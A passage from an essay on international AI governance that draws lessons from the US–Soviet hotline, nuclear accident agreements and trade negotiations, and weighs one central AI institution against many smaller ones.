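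There is little sign that the hotline led to wider agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded a partial ban on nuclear tests that same summer and opened it to all countries, but the shock of the missile crisis probably explains both agreements. France and Britain later set up their own lines to Moscow, so the idea spread through separate bilateral links rather than a common system. The hotline also took no work away from the UN, which could not have carried urgent secret messages between two leaders. A bilateral agreement can therefore be useful without affecting a multilateral one.

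A lesser-known agreement from 1971 is closer to the planned US–China incident channel. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained event that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They had run their hotline for eight years before they put in writing what such a warning should cover.

### Where AI is different

In all of these cases the governments controlled most of what they were bargaining over. A government sets its own tariffs, and the American and Soviet governments owned their warheads. Frontier models belong to companies, so two governments that agree on a test still need a developer to supply the model, as the British institute found in September 2026. Governments can still reach agreements about privately owned models, since they can pass laws that bind companies. Natorski finds that although companies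 and other groups take part in many AI forums, states still set the agenda and make the decisions. But carrying out an intergovernmental promise about AI often also requires legislation or the cooperation of companies.

AI promises are also harder to check. Estevadeordal and colleagues could measure what governments did because countries publish their tariffs. International inspectors can account for uranium by weight, but copying an AI model leaves the original intact. In the opening example, a state that doubts whether others will comply should expect less than 10 from the wide agreement. A small group of governments that trust each other may then look better, even if the wide agreement would be just as good if every state complied.

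Small groups can also reach agreement faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate tariff cuts of 26 per cent, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent, according to Cihon and colleagues. Ninety-one months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-3. An AI treaty that took that long to negotiate could base its definitions on models that nobody used any more. This strengthens the case for letting small groups work out methods first, provided they keep revising them. It also makes it less likely that governments can wait decades for separate agreements to merge, as trade agreements did.

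### One central body or many

Cihon and colleagues used this kind of history to ask whether governments should put AI under one global institution or leave it to many. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is fairly centralised under the WTO, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

The best argument for a central body is its power over other institutions. WTO rules are influential enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking them. Without such a body, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for years encouraged replacing the chemicals it was phasing out with HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases. A single institution also costs less to run and take part in. A small country or a charity can send someone to one set of meetings but not to twenty,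 and every separate body has to hire its own machine-learning experts, who are scarce.

However, a large institution is slow to create and hard to change. Companies may find it easier to influence one body than many, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be an especially difficult case because a few states have most of the technology and private companies know more about it than governments do. They also describe a choice between breadth and depth, because strict rules will drive members away and including every country will require weaker ones. Smaller agreements on single subjects might bring in powerful states that would refuse a complete package. Some scholars say this happened with an American-led climate partnership in Asia and the Pacific, which obtained voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

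It is unclear from past cases whether governments' freedom to choose a forum does more good or harm. The United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another. Rich countries moved intellectual property out of a UN trade body and eventually into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also left a deadlocked forum and got a ban elsewhere. In a smaller example from AI, Canada and France proposed an international panel in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, which began work in 2020. The bilateral proposal did reach a wider group, but only after its sponsors bypassed the G7, the first forum they tried.

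Cihon and colleagues thought a badly designed central institution could be worse than none. Instead of calling for one straight away, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies were organising themselves. Observers would check whether the bodies have contradictory rules, whether they take steps to work together, and whether anyone fills the gaps. The GATT and many smaller trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

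Guey and colleagues report that in 2025 Geith and colleagues examined more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The weak division of labour is evidence against self-organisation, because institutions that were adjusting to each other should gradually take on different jobs. This evidence is not conclusive, since some duplication is useful. For example, the American and British institutes learned a good deal from running similar tests and getting different scores.

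Guey and colleagues describe a second centre of AI governance forming around China. They treat its new organisation, WAICO, as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the existing rules. If that is right, the choice between breadth and depth becomes harder, because a central body would have to bring together two groups with different ideas of its purpose. However, the study compares founding texts and stated aims, so it can show that the two camps emphasise different things but not that their rules conflict in practice. Cihon and colleagues wanted observers to track such conflicts.
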